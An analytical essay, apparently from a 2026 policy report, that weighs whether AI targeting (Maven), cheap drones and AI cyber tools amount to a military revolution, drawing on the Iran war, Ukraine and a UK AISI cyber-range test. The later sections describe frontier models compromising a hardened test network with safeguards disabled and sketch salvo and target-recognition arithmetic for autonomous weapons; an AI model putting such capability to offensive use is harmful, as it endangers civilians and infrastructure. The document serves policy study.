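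The clearest gain is in staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. This hundredfold reduction easily meets Krepinevich's tenfold figure, but a smaller headquarters staff improves a campaign only if a shortage of staff was holding the campaign back. Staff could be in short supply in a war with China, where American forces might have to follow thousands of moving ships, vehicles and launchers at once.

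### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths.

The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and satellite images showed a sports field and blue and pink walls. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the building as a military target. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error, as did the sources in Semafor's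 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The newspaper noted a similar mistake in 1999, when the CIA's outdated maps led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

An analyst had noticed the changes at Minab in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entries. Reviewers examined the building several times without correcting its entry. Senator Kaine's office asked Hegseth in a 2026 letter why the site kept passing these reviews.

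In September 2026 Bloomberg, citing people involved in the internal review, reported a larger role for AI. Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that the software had cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

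These reports are compatible. The error began in a database that people had failed to correct, and Maven carried it into the strike plan. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it turned it into decisions faster, with fewer chances to check it. This is plausible, but the earlier reviews weaken the argument because people working at an ordinary pace had missed the same error for years. A planner using a paper list from the same database could also have chosen the school.

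Investigators have not publicly established whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. It is also unclear whether anyone did target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence, or asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images, which would probably have revealed the school. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

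Software might also have prevented the strike, since an automatic comparison with a public map could have flagged the school for a person to examine. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues more generally that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. That requires people with the time and authority to disagree with the machine, but The Intercept reports that Central Command has cut its team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one.

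Nobody can calculate an error rate for the campaign from the official record. In May Cooper told the senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties. But Arquilla reports in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals. Some of these buildings may have been lawful targets, and some may have been hit by Israel. Without investigations, it is impossible to tell how many strikes were mistakes, or whether Maven made mistakes more or less common than in earlier wars.

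### What the bombing achieved

The official case for the campaign consists mostly of totals. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House announced on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 connected with command and control. The Pentagon has also published figures on its staff's use of Maven, and in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* a spokesperson reports that peak daily use of the language models rose about 45-fold during the war. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity had produced, and heavy use does not show that the strikes achieved anything.

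Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but brought no strategic success and did not fundamentally change how America fights. He compares the number of targets to the number of sorties flown over Vietnam, a notoriously bad guide to who was winning. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) likewise credits the United States with dominating the skies. Yet Iran kept firing missiles and drones at countries across the region, and in June its government was still in place and controlled passage through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil.

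Destroying more targets around the strait need not bring victory closer, because Iran only had to make shipowners believe that a ship might be hit. The existence of the threat did as much to stop traffic as its size (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Suppose Iran began with 1,000 weapons that could reach the strait and American strikes destroyed 95 per cent of them. The campaign would look like a great success, but ships would still have to sail past the other 50 weapons. Tripling the number of strikes a day would not help much if sensors could not find those last weapons.

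Breaking Defense (2026) distinguishes a war of destruction, which the United States won, from a contest over which side would tolerate its losses longer. Iran was fighting for its government's survival and could accept bombed airfields and dead generals. The United States had less at stake and wanted the economic disruption to end. When air power failed to open the strait, the United States turned to a naval blockade of Iranian oil exports.

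There is still a reasonable case for the campaign. American forces destroyed a large part of a regional power's military equipment and lost seven service members. If the aim was to weaken Iran's armed forces, they succeeded, and AI may have helped them do it with fewer staff. The politicians and commanders who expected bombing to achieve more would then be responsible for the failure at Hormuz.

A second defence is that the speed was valuable and American commanders wasted it. In Just Security, Schmitt argues that the United States did not follow up the tempo and scale of its first strikes, which gave Iran time to rebuild and adapt. On this view, air power works when planners choose each target for its effect on the war's objectives. Maven could plausibly have sped up a second blow. But the pace of strikes fell even though the software could supposedly process 5,000 targets a day, so a lack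 of analysis was probably not the reason. Choosing targets for their political effect also requires judging what Iran's leaders would do, and faster image recognition does not help much with that.

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, is harsher, arguing that strategic air power failed again even with AI's help. He calculates that 500 targets a day left just under three minutes to consider each one, but this assumes that one person approved every target in turn, around the clock. Several teams working at once would have had longer, though how much longer is not public. His historical argument is stronger. American bombing did not win the wars in Korea or Vietnam, and in Afghanistan in 2001 it brought down the Taliban only after commanders switched it to supporting local fighters. Arquilla therefore expects AI to be more useful in supporting troops and ships than in bombing an enemy's homeland.

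This history also limits what we can learn about AI from the war. If bombing rarely wins wars alone, a bombing campaign with Maven was likely to fail for the same reason as one without it. Its failure is good evidence that faster targeting does not fix strategic bombing, though some Air Force generals have told Arquilla they hope it will. It is much weaker evidence about how useful the same software would be to an army defending its own territory.

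### What an earlier force could have done

Losing a war does not prove that an army's methods were ordinary. Germany lost the Second World War despite its methods of 1940, and a country can fight brilliantly and still lose because it chose too many enemies or an impossible aim. The campaign test allows for this by comparing a campaign's results with what an equally skilled force could have done without the technology.

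A campaign that uses AI has to be compared with a real earlier campaign. Otherwise, someone who believes AI is a revolution could blame the strategy for every failure. In 1940 the German army quickly beat France, which it had failed to beat between 1914 and 1918 over much of the same ground, so its methods had clearly improved.

Two earlier American-led air campaigns give no reason to think that the 2026 campaign against Iran achieved something that had been out of reach before AI. In 1991 the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days, the same length as the campaign against Iran, and the Iraqi army was still in Kuwait when the ground attack began. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw from Kosovo, a kind of political concession that the United States did not get from Iran. Kosovo was an easier case, because Serbia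 was a smaller country with no oil route to close, and its leader was giving up a province rather than his government.

AI targeting has therefore not passed the test of campaign results, but it has not clearly failed either, because Iran would be a difficult opponent for any air force and nobody knows how the war would have gone if planners had worked as slowly as they did in 2003. Steckler's finding counts against the claim that Maven has already transformed American warfare. Maven may still have brought smaller gains that the strategic outcome would not show, such as fewer aircraft lost or fewer missiles fired at American bases.

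Success against mobile missile launchers would be a better test of AI targeting than the total number of strikes, because speed matters when a launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew many sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a US Air Force survey after the war could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. If Maven enabled American aircraft to find launchers in Iran and hit a large share of them before they fired, that would be a real improvement over an earlier force. The total of 13,000 targets doesn't show whether this happened, because a launcher hit in time and an empty barracks each count as one target.

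## Does it make established forces obsolete

By early April 2026, American and Israeli aircraft had broad freedom of action over Iran. But Iran and its allied militias were still launching 20 to 50 attack drones a day, according to *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* (Nadimi, 2026). If an air force can control the sky but not stop attacks through it, that control has lost some of its value. The last of the five tests, Hundley's criterion, is whether such a loss has made a core competence unreliable. The competences in dispute are controlling the air, massing troops to break through a front, and fighting from bases and ships close to the enemy.

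### Precise mass and a divided sky

*The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), by Ukraine's defence minister of 2019–20, makes the fullest argument that these abilities are failing. By his standard, which resembles Hundley's, a revolution has occurred when armies that apply the established doctrine stop getting the results they expect and can no longer compete. Unlike Hundley, he excludes the railway, because it transformed supply but left battlefield doctrine largely unchanged.

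His central idea is "precise mass", a term he shares with Michael Horowitz. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn define it as the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate, and increasingly autonomous weapons. Guided weapons used to be scarce. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz recalls that a dozen bombers might once have attacked a single factory, and that the United States later learned to send one weapon through a chosen window. American forces therefore became smaller and more expensive, and would soon run out of weapons in a long war.

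Cheap drones let an army make accurate strikes in large numbers. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025, mostly small ones for the front. Its newer "mid-strike" drones attack depots, command posts and air defences 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front line, targets that NATO plans to hit with crewed aircraft and long-range missiles.

Zagorodnyuk's most original argument is about the air. NATO doctrine defines air superiority as the ability to operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from the enemy. Air forces have usually won it by destroying a limited number of expensive aircraft, radars and missile batteries, after which troops on the ground could move fairly safely. Drones have divided the air into layers, from high-altitude reconnaissance craft through long-range attack drones to small ones flying tens or hundreds of metres up, and each layer needs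 its own sensors and weapons. Fighters that have cleared the sky at 10,000 metres can do little about a quadcopter launched from a cellar. Zagorodnyuk calls this kind of air superiority "band-limited" because it holds at some heights and not at others.

Gathering troops for an attack is already very dangerous in Ukraine, and it stays dangerous even under friendly aircraft. Zagorodnyuk notes that earlier military revolutions mostly helped the attacker, while this one helps the defender, at least for now.

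He also counts rapid adaptation as a source of strength. An army that changes its weapons every few weeks can overtake one that began the war with better weapons. When a Ukrainian brigade's workshop improves a drone, the change spreads through personal contacts and messaging groups, so other units don't have to wait for a headquarters. American units often cannot repair their own equipment, because manufacturers control the software and maintenance data.

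According to Zagorodnyuk, drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. If those figures are right, a soldier in a drone unit causes, on average, at least 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. That ratio is a poor measure of military value, because the rest of the force includes the infantry who hold the line and the drivers and medics who support them.

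His evidence about air superiority is weaker. Neither army in Ukraine has had it, so the war there can't show what drones do to a force that has it. The war with Iran comes closer to showing this.

### Iran's drones and the price of stopping them

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region in 39 days, Foreign Affairs reports. Nadimi estimates that defenders intercepted about 90 per cent of the drones, and that Iran fired 85 to 90 per cent of them in the first two to three weeks. The United Arab Emirates faced about half. By 4 March it had detected 941 drones and intercepted 876 (93 per cent), according to Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026).

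Later Emirati totals can't be used to calculate an interception rate. Khaleej Times' *UAE intercepts 17 ballistic missiles, 35 drones after US-Iran ceasefire* (2026) gives 2,256 drones intercepted by 8 April. Even without that day's 35, this is slightly more than the 2,210 that Nadimi counts as aimed at the country by the day before, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) also puts the regional rate above 90 per cent, and credits years of preparation and a large reinforcement of missile batteries and aircraft.

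Most of the drones were of the Shahed family. A Shahed-136 costs $20,000 to $50,000, flies up to 2,000 kilometres and can hit a fixed target using ordinary precision guidance, without advanced AI. The table compares the price of one shot from various defences with the price of a Shahed, using both the usual estimate of $35,000 and a recent low estimate of $7,000. The prices come from Horowitz and Kahn, Scharre (2026), CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* and, for the guided rocket, IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*.

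| Defence | Price per shot | Multiple of a $35,000 drone | Multiple of a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Guided rocket fired by a fighter | $20,000–30,000 | 0.6–0.9 | 3–4 |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | About 0.1 | 0.3–0.6 |

Defenders fired Patriots at few of the drones, so the first row does not describe the whole campaign, though people often quote it as if it did. Fabian Hoffmann of the University of Oslo, quoted in the press article *$6m fireworks*, thinks that missile-defence systems stopped only 5 to 10 per cent of the drones, and that aircraft and cheaper weapons stopped the rest. The article works through an example with 887 missiles and 2,581 drones shot down. If the defenders used two interceptors for each missile and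 one for every 20 drones, they would have used about 1,900, of which about 130, or 7 per cent, went to drones.

Even so, if all 130 were Patriots, they cost about $520 million, nearly six times the price of the 2,581 drones. The share may also have been higher at the start. Ukrainian advisers in the region told War on the Rocks that Gulf crews had fired "thoughtlessly", using several of their best missiles against drones. But by Hoffmann's estimate, ballistic missiles did far more than drones to deplete the stocks. The defenders used over 1,000 of the region's 1,800 to 2,300 Patriot interceptors in the first ten days, and Lockheed Martin made only about 600 in all of 2025.

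Price ratios also omit the value of what the interceptor protects. A $4 million missile that saves a $300 million radar aircraft is worth its price, provided the defender still has missiles for the next attack. The ratio matters most in a long war, when the side with the expensive weapon runs out first.

Ukraine faces more Shaheds than the Gulf states did but worries less about each one. Nadimi calculates that Russia launched over 10,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine during nearly the same weeks, and that the defenders stopped a similar share. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) reports that Ukrainians generally regard Shaheds as a low-level threat, and shoot them down with machine guns on trucks, guns on aircraft and interceptor drones. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that the country built over 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and that more than 60 per cent succeed in combat. At that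 success rate, a kill costs about $5,000.

The price gap in the Gulf was therefore mostly a failure to prepare. The United States and Britain had already received a warning in the Red Sea. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* recounts how the Royal Navy fired £1 million missiles at cheap drones there before American forces turned to naval guns and guided rockets. On Hundley's criterion, an ability that works again after such an adjustment isn't obsolete. The adjustment also brings problems. In the crowded air over Kuwait, defenders shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

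Established air power also attacked the drones at their source. American commanders said at the end of March that launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent and that strikes had damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's drone factories. CSBA's *The Arsenal as the Battlefield* argues that the destruction of arms factories may be a more important sign of future wars than the drones themselves. Yet at the end of March US intelligence could confirm the loss of only about a third of Iran's drone capability, and Iran still carried out about 137 launches on the day of the ceasefire. Control of the upper air greatly reduced the threat from the lower air but did not end it, which is roughly what one would expect from Zagorodnyuk's layers.

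### Bases within reach

If any American core competence no longer works, it is probably fighting from bases and ships near the enemy. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) argues that US strategy has long assumed these bases and ships would be nearly safe. In 1991 one Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American service members in Saudi Arabia, but most of the others did little damage to bases. In 2026 Iran hit more than 200 targets in seven countries and injured over 400 American personnel. It aimed at hangars, fuel stores, radars and command posts, and the threat of further strikes forced staff to leave many other sites. The US Navy was reluctant to send destroyers into the Gulf.

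Scharre reports that Iran destroyed an E-3 early-warning plane, leaving the United States with 15, and struck five refuelling tankers, among other aircraft. Without such aircraft, fighters can't fly as far or see as much. At sea, Ukraine used drone boats, which cost around $300,000 each, and anti-ship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in about two years.

Brookings also concedes that Iran did not prevent the United States from projecting power into the region. American forces still struck their 13,000 targets. Projecting power there has become more dangerous and expensive but remains possible, so the case does not yet meet Hundley's criterion.

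Drones and AI also deserve only part of the credit. Scharre attributes the losses of the E-3 and the tankers to missiles, which are part of the older precision-strike revolution. Some of the aircraft Iran hit stood in the open in predictable places, and Biddle found that mistakes of this sort hurt the Iraqis badly in 1991. Concrete shelters and moving aircraft often would have saved some of them. China would be a much harder test, because it has far more missiles and drones than Iran. If it could keep American aircraft out of their Asian bases for weeks, the ability would have failed against a major rival, though mainly because of missiles.

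### The case that drones fill a gap

Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024), the best-known statement of the sceptical view, found that drones had changed the battlefield in Ukraine without the disruption of a revolution in military affairs. Most drones had human pilots, few were part of a wider network, and their small size limited them to local effects. Each side quickly copied the other, so neither gained a decisive edge. Artillery still produced far more firepower than drones.

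Pettyjohn rated drones' scouting and artillery spotting above their strikes, but drone strikes have since become the main cause of casualties. Ukraine's drones are also better connected now. Its Delta system combines reports from drones, acoustic sensors, satellites and soldiers into a shared picture, so a crew can often attack within minutes of a sighting, though most drones still need a pilot.

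Pettyjohn acknowledged that more autonomous and better-connected drones might one day revolutionise warfare. CNAS introduces *Countering the Swarm*, a later study by Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, by saying that decades of American air dominance have given way to a much more hostile world. This warning is stronger than the one in 2024, but it is compatible with the earlier judgement on Ukraine.

In 2025, Salinas and LeVay saw drones as the leading edge of a military revolution. They reversed that position in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026). While reading military history for his doctoral exams, Salinas, a US Army officer, came to think that soldiers' training and institutions matter more than their weapons. He and LeVay say that the war did not change their minds.

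Salinas and LeVay use medieval cavalry as their model. They think it became dominant for political reasons, not because of the stirrup, as some historians once argued. The Roman state could raise the taxes to pay and drill large infantry forces, while its successors could afford only small numbers of mounted warriors. Poorly drilled foot soldiers broke and ran, and riders cut them down. When Swiss towns and cantons again produced disciplined infantry, their pikemen beat mounted knights without any new technology.

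On this view, Russia's army in 2022 resembled bad medieval infantry. Its columns outran their supplies, its infantry failed to protect its tanks, and its air force gave the advance little steady support. The front then stopped moving, which suits drone crews because they can work from fixed positions. An army that moved quickly under its own air cover would overrun the crews or drive them away. Salinas and LeVay compare drones to English longbows, which needed open ground and time to prepare, both of which a disciplined enemy could deny.

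The order of events supports them. The air-power analyst Justin Bronk wrote in Foreign Affairs that neither army had been able to carry out large combined-arms operations since mid-2023, after both had lost many of their best armoured units. Small attack drones became the main killer only later, so they can't have caused the original deadlock, though they may now be prolonging it.

Although Salinas and LeVay do not draw this conclusion, the cavalry comparison also suggests that drones could decide most wars without ever beating the best army, if only a few armies today can move as well as the argument requires. Knights were a leading force in Europe for centuries, and a prince without good infantry still had to face them. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that they may have judged Russia by a Western preference for manoeuvre and low casualties.

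Layton Mandle of the US Army War College reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2025) argues that small drones are not revolutionary because they have not changed strategic outcomes, countermeasures are catching up, and the drones still depend on human control. Mandle cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and usually hit ones that mines or missiles have already stopped.

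The first reason sets too high a bar, since it would also rule out the German methods of 1940. Mandle also expects the Russian and Ukrainian armies to undo early changes in force structure as they centralise their drone units. Both countries have since kept permanent branches for uncrewed systems, which looks more like lasting change. The point about manpower is stronger, because Ukraine can build millions of drones and is still short of soldiers, and drones can't occupy a town.

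Greenwood, citing the political scientist Kendrick Kuo, warns against deciding too early that a military service's old skills are obsolete. After 1945 the US Air Force concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing and neglected close support for troops, which it then needed in Korea. An army that gave up its tanks because of the war in Ukraine could make the same mistake.

### Would a better army break through?

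Zagorodnyuk and his critics agree about most of what has happened in Ukraine. They disagree about how drones would affect an army with trained infantry, plenty of artillery and control of the upper air. Salinas and LeVay expect drones to be a deadly nuisance to such an army. Zagorodnyuk thinks its control of the upper air would no longer protect its troops.

The Iran war does not settle this, because the United States controlled the upper air but never tried to move an army through a defended front. The Ukrainian assaults that Watling studied suggest that troops can still concentrate for a short time, but do not show whether a whole division could. Salinas and LeVay note that drones have not been used in a "meeting engagement", a battle in which two large forces run into each other before either has dug in.

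Such a battle, or an attack by an army with air superiority, would be strong evidence either way. If brigades could stay together for several days, advance tens of kilometres and lose no more than in earlier successful offensives, the sceptics would be right. If they lost most of their vehicles to low-flying drones despite having friendly fighters overhead, massing troops would no longer work as a core competence.

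Exercises could give an earlier answer, as long as the opposing side could fly its drones freely and umpires counted the losses honestly. According to Zagorodnyuk, exercises and war games in 2025 revealed a "shocking lack of preparedness" in NATO. Because those forces were unprepared, a fair test of whether established forces are obsolete would be to repeat the same exercises after a year or two of training against drones.

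### Cheap hardware or AI

On the present evidence, most of the change comes from cheap hardware rather than AI. Horowitz remarks that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch precision weapons, and Zagorodnyuk says much of the intelligence behind drone warfare is human. He warns that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often perform worse than people expect. The strongest current argument for a new revolution in military affairs therefore rests mostly on price and numbers, with AI secondary.

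The claims for AI are forecasts. Scharre expects swarms of thousands of drones that react to one another faster than human pilots could, with each operator commanding hundreds at a time. Mandle is sceptical about today's drones but thinks such swarms would be revolutionary, because only another swarm could respond quickly enough.

The number of drones that one operator can fly would help to measure how much AI contributes. An FPV crew now flies one drone at a time. If crews began to fly 20 each without a fall in the hit rate, the software would be doing something that cheap motors and cameras can't. A simpler test would be a trial of interceptor drones with onboard AI, which CSIS recommends for recognising targets and dividing them among the drones. Ukraine's claimed success rate of just over 60 per cent provides a rough baseline. If identical interceptors with the software stopped 90 per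 cent of targets, AI would deserve much of the credit, whereas a rise to 65 per cent would suggest that numbers and trained crews matter more.

### Who gains when everyone has it

Pettyjohn treats rapid copying as evidence against a revolution, but a method can stay in use after its inventor loses the lead, as German armoured warfare did. Copying changes who benefits. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, so Germany had less of a gap to close in the next race. Britain still had more of the new ships in 1914, but it had spent heavily to stay ahead.

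Horowitz's work on adoption implies that no country will keep a lead in cheap drones for long, because the drones draw on civilian technology. A country also does not need to be first. Prussia beat France in 1870 because it made better use of the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which it had invented.

Scharre thinks the United States loses from this even if no rival gains a special advantage, because it has relied on a technological lead that it can no longer have. Ukraine builds 4 million drones a year, while the US Army was acquiring 50,000. The Chinese company DJI dominates the small-drone market, and even American-made drones often contain Chinese parts. CFR's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* reports that the entire US military fielded only 16,000 unmanned aircraft in 2026.

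Whether established forces become obsolete depends partly on what their governments choose to buy. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, and they argue that the strongest countries could gain from it too. American forces used LUCAS, their copy of the Shahed drone, in the first wave of attacks on Iran.

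Iran and Ukraine have mostly used cheap precision weapons to limit what a stronger enemy can do. Iran could keep ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, but it could not protect its airspace, its factories or its supreme leader, who died in the first strikes. So far the spread of drones has had more effect on what a strong country can do cheaply than on which countries are strong.

If software comes to do more of the fighting, the countries with the most chips may recover some of the advantage they lost to cheap drones. Scharre judges that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train theirs on the output of American models. But running AI across a whole armed force takes a great deal of computing power, which Scharre compares to factory capacity in the industrial age. Scharre therefore wants tighter export controls on chips, hoping to stretch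 the American lead from about three months to 18.

The Pentagon plans to buy 340,000 cheap drones by 2027 and is expanding its production of cheap interceptors. If a country of Iran's size can still hit American bases as often once these weapons are in service and aircraft have proper shelters, the spread of the technology will have permanently narrowed the gap between such countries and the United States. If successful attacks fall sharply, that would mean the losses of 2026 came from a lack of preparation. The next crisis may give an earlier sign, because American commanders will have to decide how close to the enemy they are still willing to park their tankers.

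## Where today's wars may mislead: cyber attack, full autonomy and nuclear forces

The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran are evidence about the AI that armed forces had at the time, most of which was narrow. The networks that steer drones recognise a limited set of objects, and Maven's published accuracy figures date from 2024. Palantir later added a language model to Maven, but the strongest models of late 2026 came out after the bombing of Iran stopped. Armed forces also take time to approve and install new software, so a war in 2027 might still mostly test models from 2026 or earlier.

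The five tests are also slow. Judging persistence takes a year of fighting, and judging reorganisation can take twenty years. Those periods suit weapons that factories have to build and soldiers have to learn to use, but software can spread to thousands of machines in a day. If software changed warfare within a few months, the tests might give the right answer too late to be useful. The atomic bomb, which surprised almost everyone, is a partial precedent.

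In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith argues that AI also differs in kind from earlier military technology because it can influence how commanders interpret their aims, question assumptions and compare plans, whereas a new weapon changes the means they have. An army could then fight better with the same tanks and units, and an observer counting equipment and brigades would miss the improvement. Better decisions should still produce better campaigns, so the test of campaign results would eventually show the improvement.

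A fast break could most plausibly come from cyber attack, from weapons that need no operator, or from new ways to find nuclear forces.

### Cyber attack

Breaking into a well-protected network has usually taken skilled people days or weeks, and every state has a limited number of such people. Software that could do the work alone would remove that limit, and a state could attack thousands of power companies, ports and military suppliers at once.

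The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how close this is. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It spent five months designing and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for the models to find. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

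| OpenAI model | Completed runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

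The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. Staff who notice an intruder can disconnect machines and lock accounts, and an attack lasting 15 hours gives them time to do it. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models, although a government with its own models would not face them.

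A pass-or-fail test on one network can also make steady progress look like a leap, because a model that is slightly too weak scores zero and a slightly stronger one may score 100 per cent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on graded challenges, including some on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14 to 63 per cent. These are large gains between two models from the same company, but well short of tenfold. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

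Breaking into a network is also far from enough to win a war. For Hundley, a revolution in cyberspace required damage serious enough to alter the course of a conflict. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including ones that Ukraine's forces relied on, but the troops switched to other links and kept fighting.

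AI could change this by making attacks more frequent than repairs. If an attacker disables a fixed number of networks each day, the average number out of action is the daily number multiplied by the days each repair takes. Five successful attacks a day and two-day repairs would leave ten networks down at any time, which a country could tolerate. Five hundred a day would leave 1,000 down. If the defenders' AI cut repairs to half a day, the number of networks down would fall to 250. The military effect therefore depends as much on how fast the victim recovers as on how easily the attacker gets in.

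Defenders are already using the same models. AISI spent two weeks searching its own cloud systems with them and found a mistake that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes civil servants testing the models for the government's wider cyber defence. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month.

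Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, still expects AI to help attackers more because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, while a defender also has to persuade an organisation to install the fix and accept the disruption. This is particularly hard for armed forces, which keep old equipment in service for decades and cannot easily take a warship's computers offline.

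So far, real attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things more often. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says that in November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. There is less evidence about states. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services and gains from alarm about cyber attacks, and nothing the report describes altered a conflict.

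A state with the best model may not keep its lead for long. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leading models in cyber performance, and about seven months behind on the simulated company network. AISI warns that these figures do not predict how soon open models will match the leading models' latest jumps. If they do so within a year, though, smaller states and criminals will have the same tools, and the leader will have had them to itself for only months.

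An early sign of a break from today's wars would be a model that compromised a network while people were defending it with AI. In a war, the sign would be an outage that lasts for weeks, or one that commanders plan an offensive around. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That will be easy to check by November 2028, but an attack would mean little for military power if the service came back the next day.

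### Weapons without operators

Once launched, a fully autonomous weapon would need no pilot, radio link or cable, and its crew could stay far from the enemy. Governments might also find it easier to start or continue a war in which they were mostly losing machines.

Removing the pilots would not necessarily let an army fly more drones in total. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025 and planned to buy 9 million drones in 2026, which is about half a drone a day for each of those pilots. The number of pilots matters more in a single attack, because 100 crews covering a sector can fly only about 100 drones at once, however many are in storage.

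When an attacker sends more drones at once, the number that get through rises disproportionately. If the defenders can stop 80 drones in one attack, 20 out of 100 piloted drones get through. Out of 1,000 autonomous drones, 920 get through, which is 46 times as many from an attack ten times the size. Even if half of those hit the wrong thing, 460 would hit real targets. Davis borrowed this salvo arithmetic from Hughes, and it explains why some sceptics about today's drones make an exception for autonomous swarms.

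The harder problem is recognising targets. A fully autonomous drone has to choose its own target, whereas software that takes over for the last stretch of a flight only has to follow one that a person has chosen. How reliably the drone chooses depends heavily on what else is around. Suppose a network recognises 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of all others. Over a town with 1,000 vehicles, ten of them belonging to the enemy, it would flag about ten correctly and 20 by mistake, so about two-thirds of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles. On a stretch of front where 900 of 1,000 vehicles belonged to the enemy, the same network would flag 855 correctly and two by mistake. Full autonomy is therefore likely to work first in places that civilians have left, or at sea, where there is little else to confuse with a warship.

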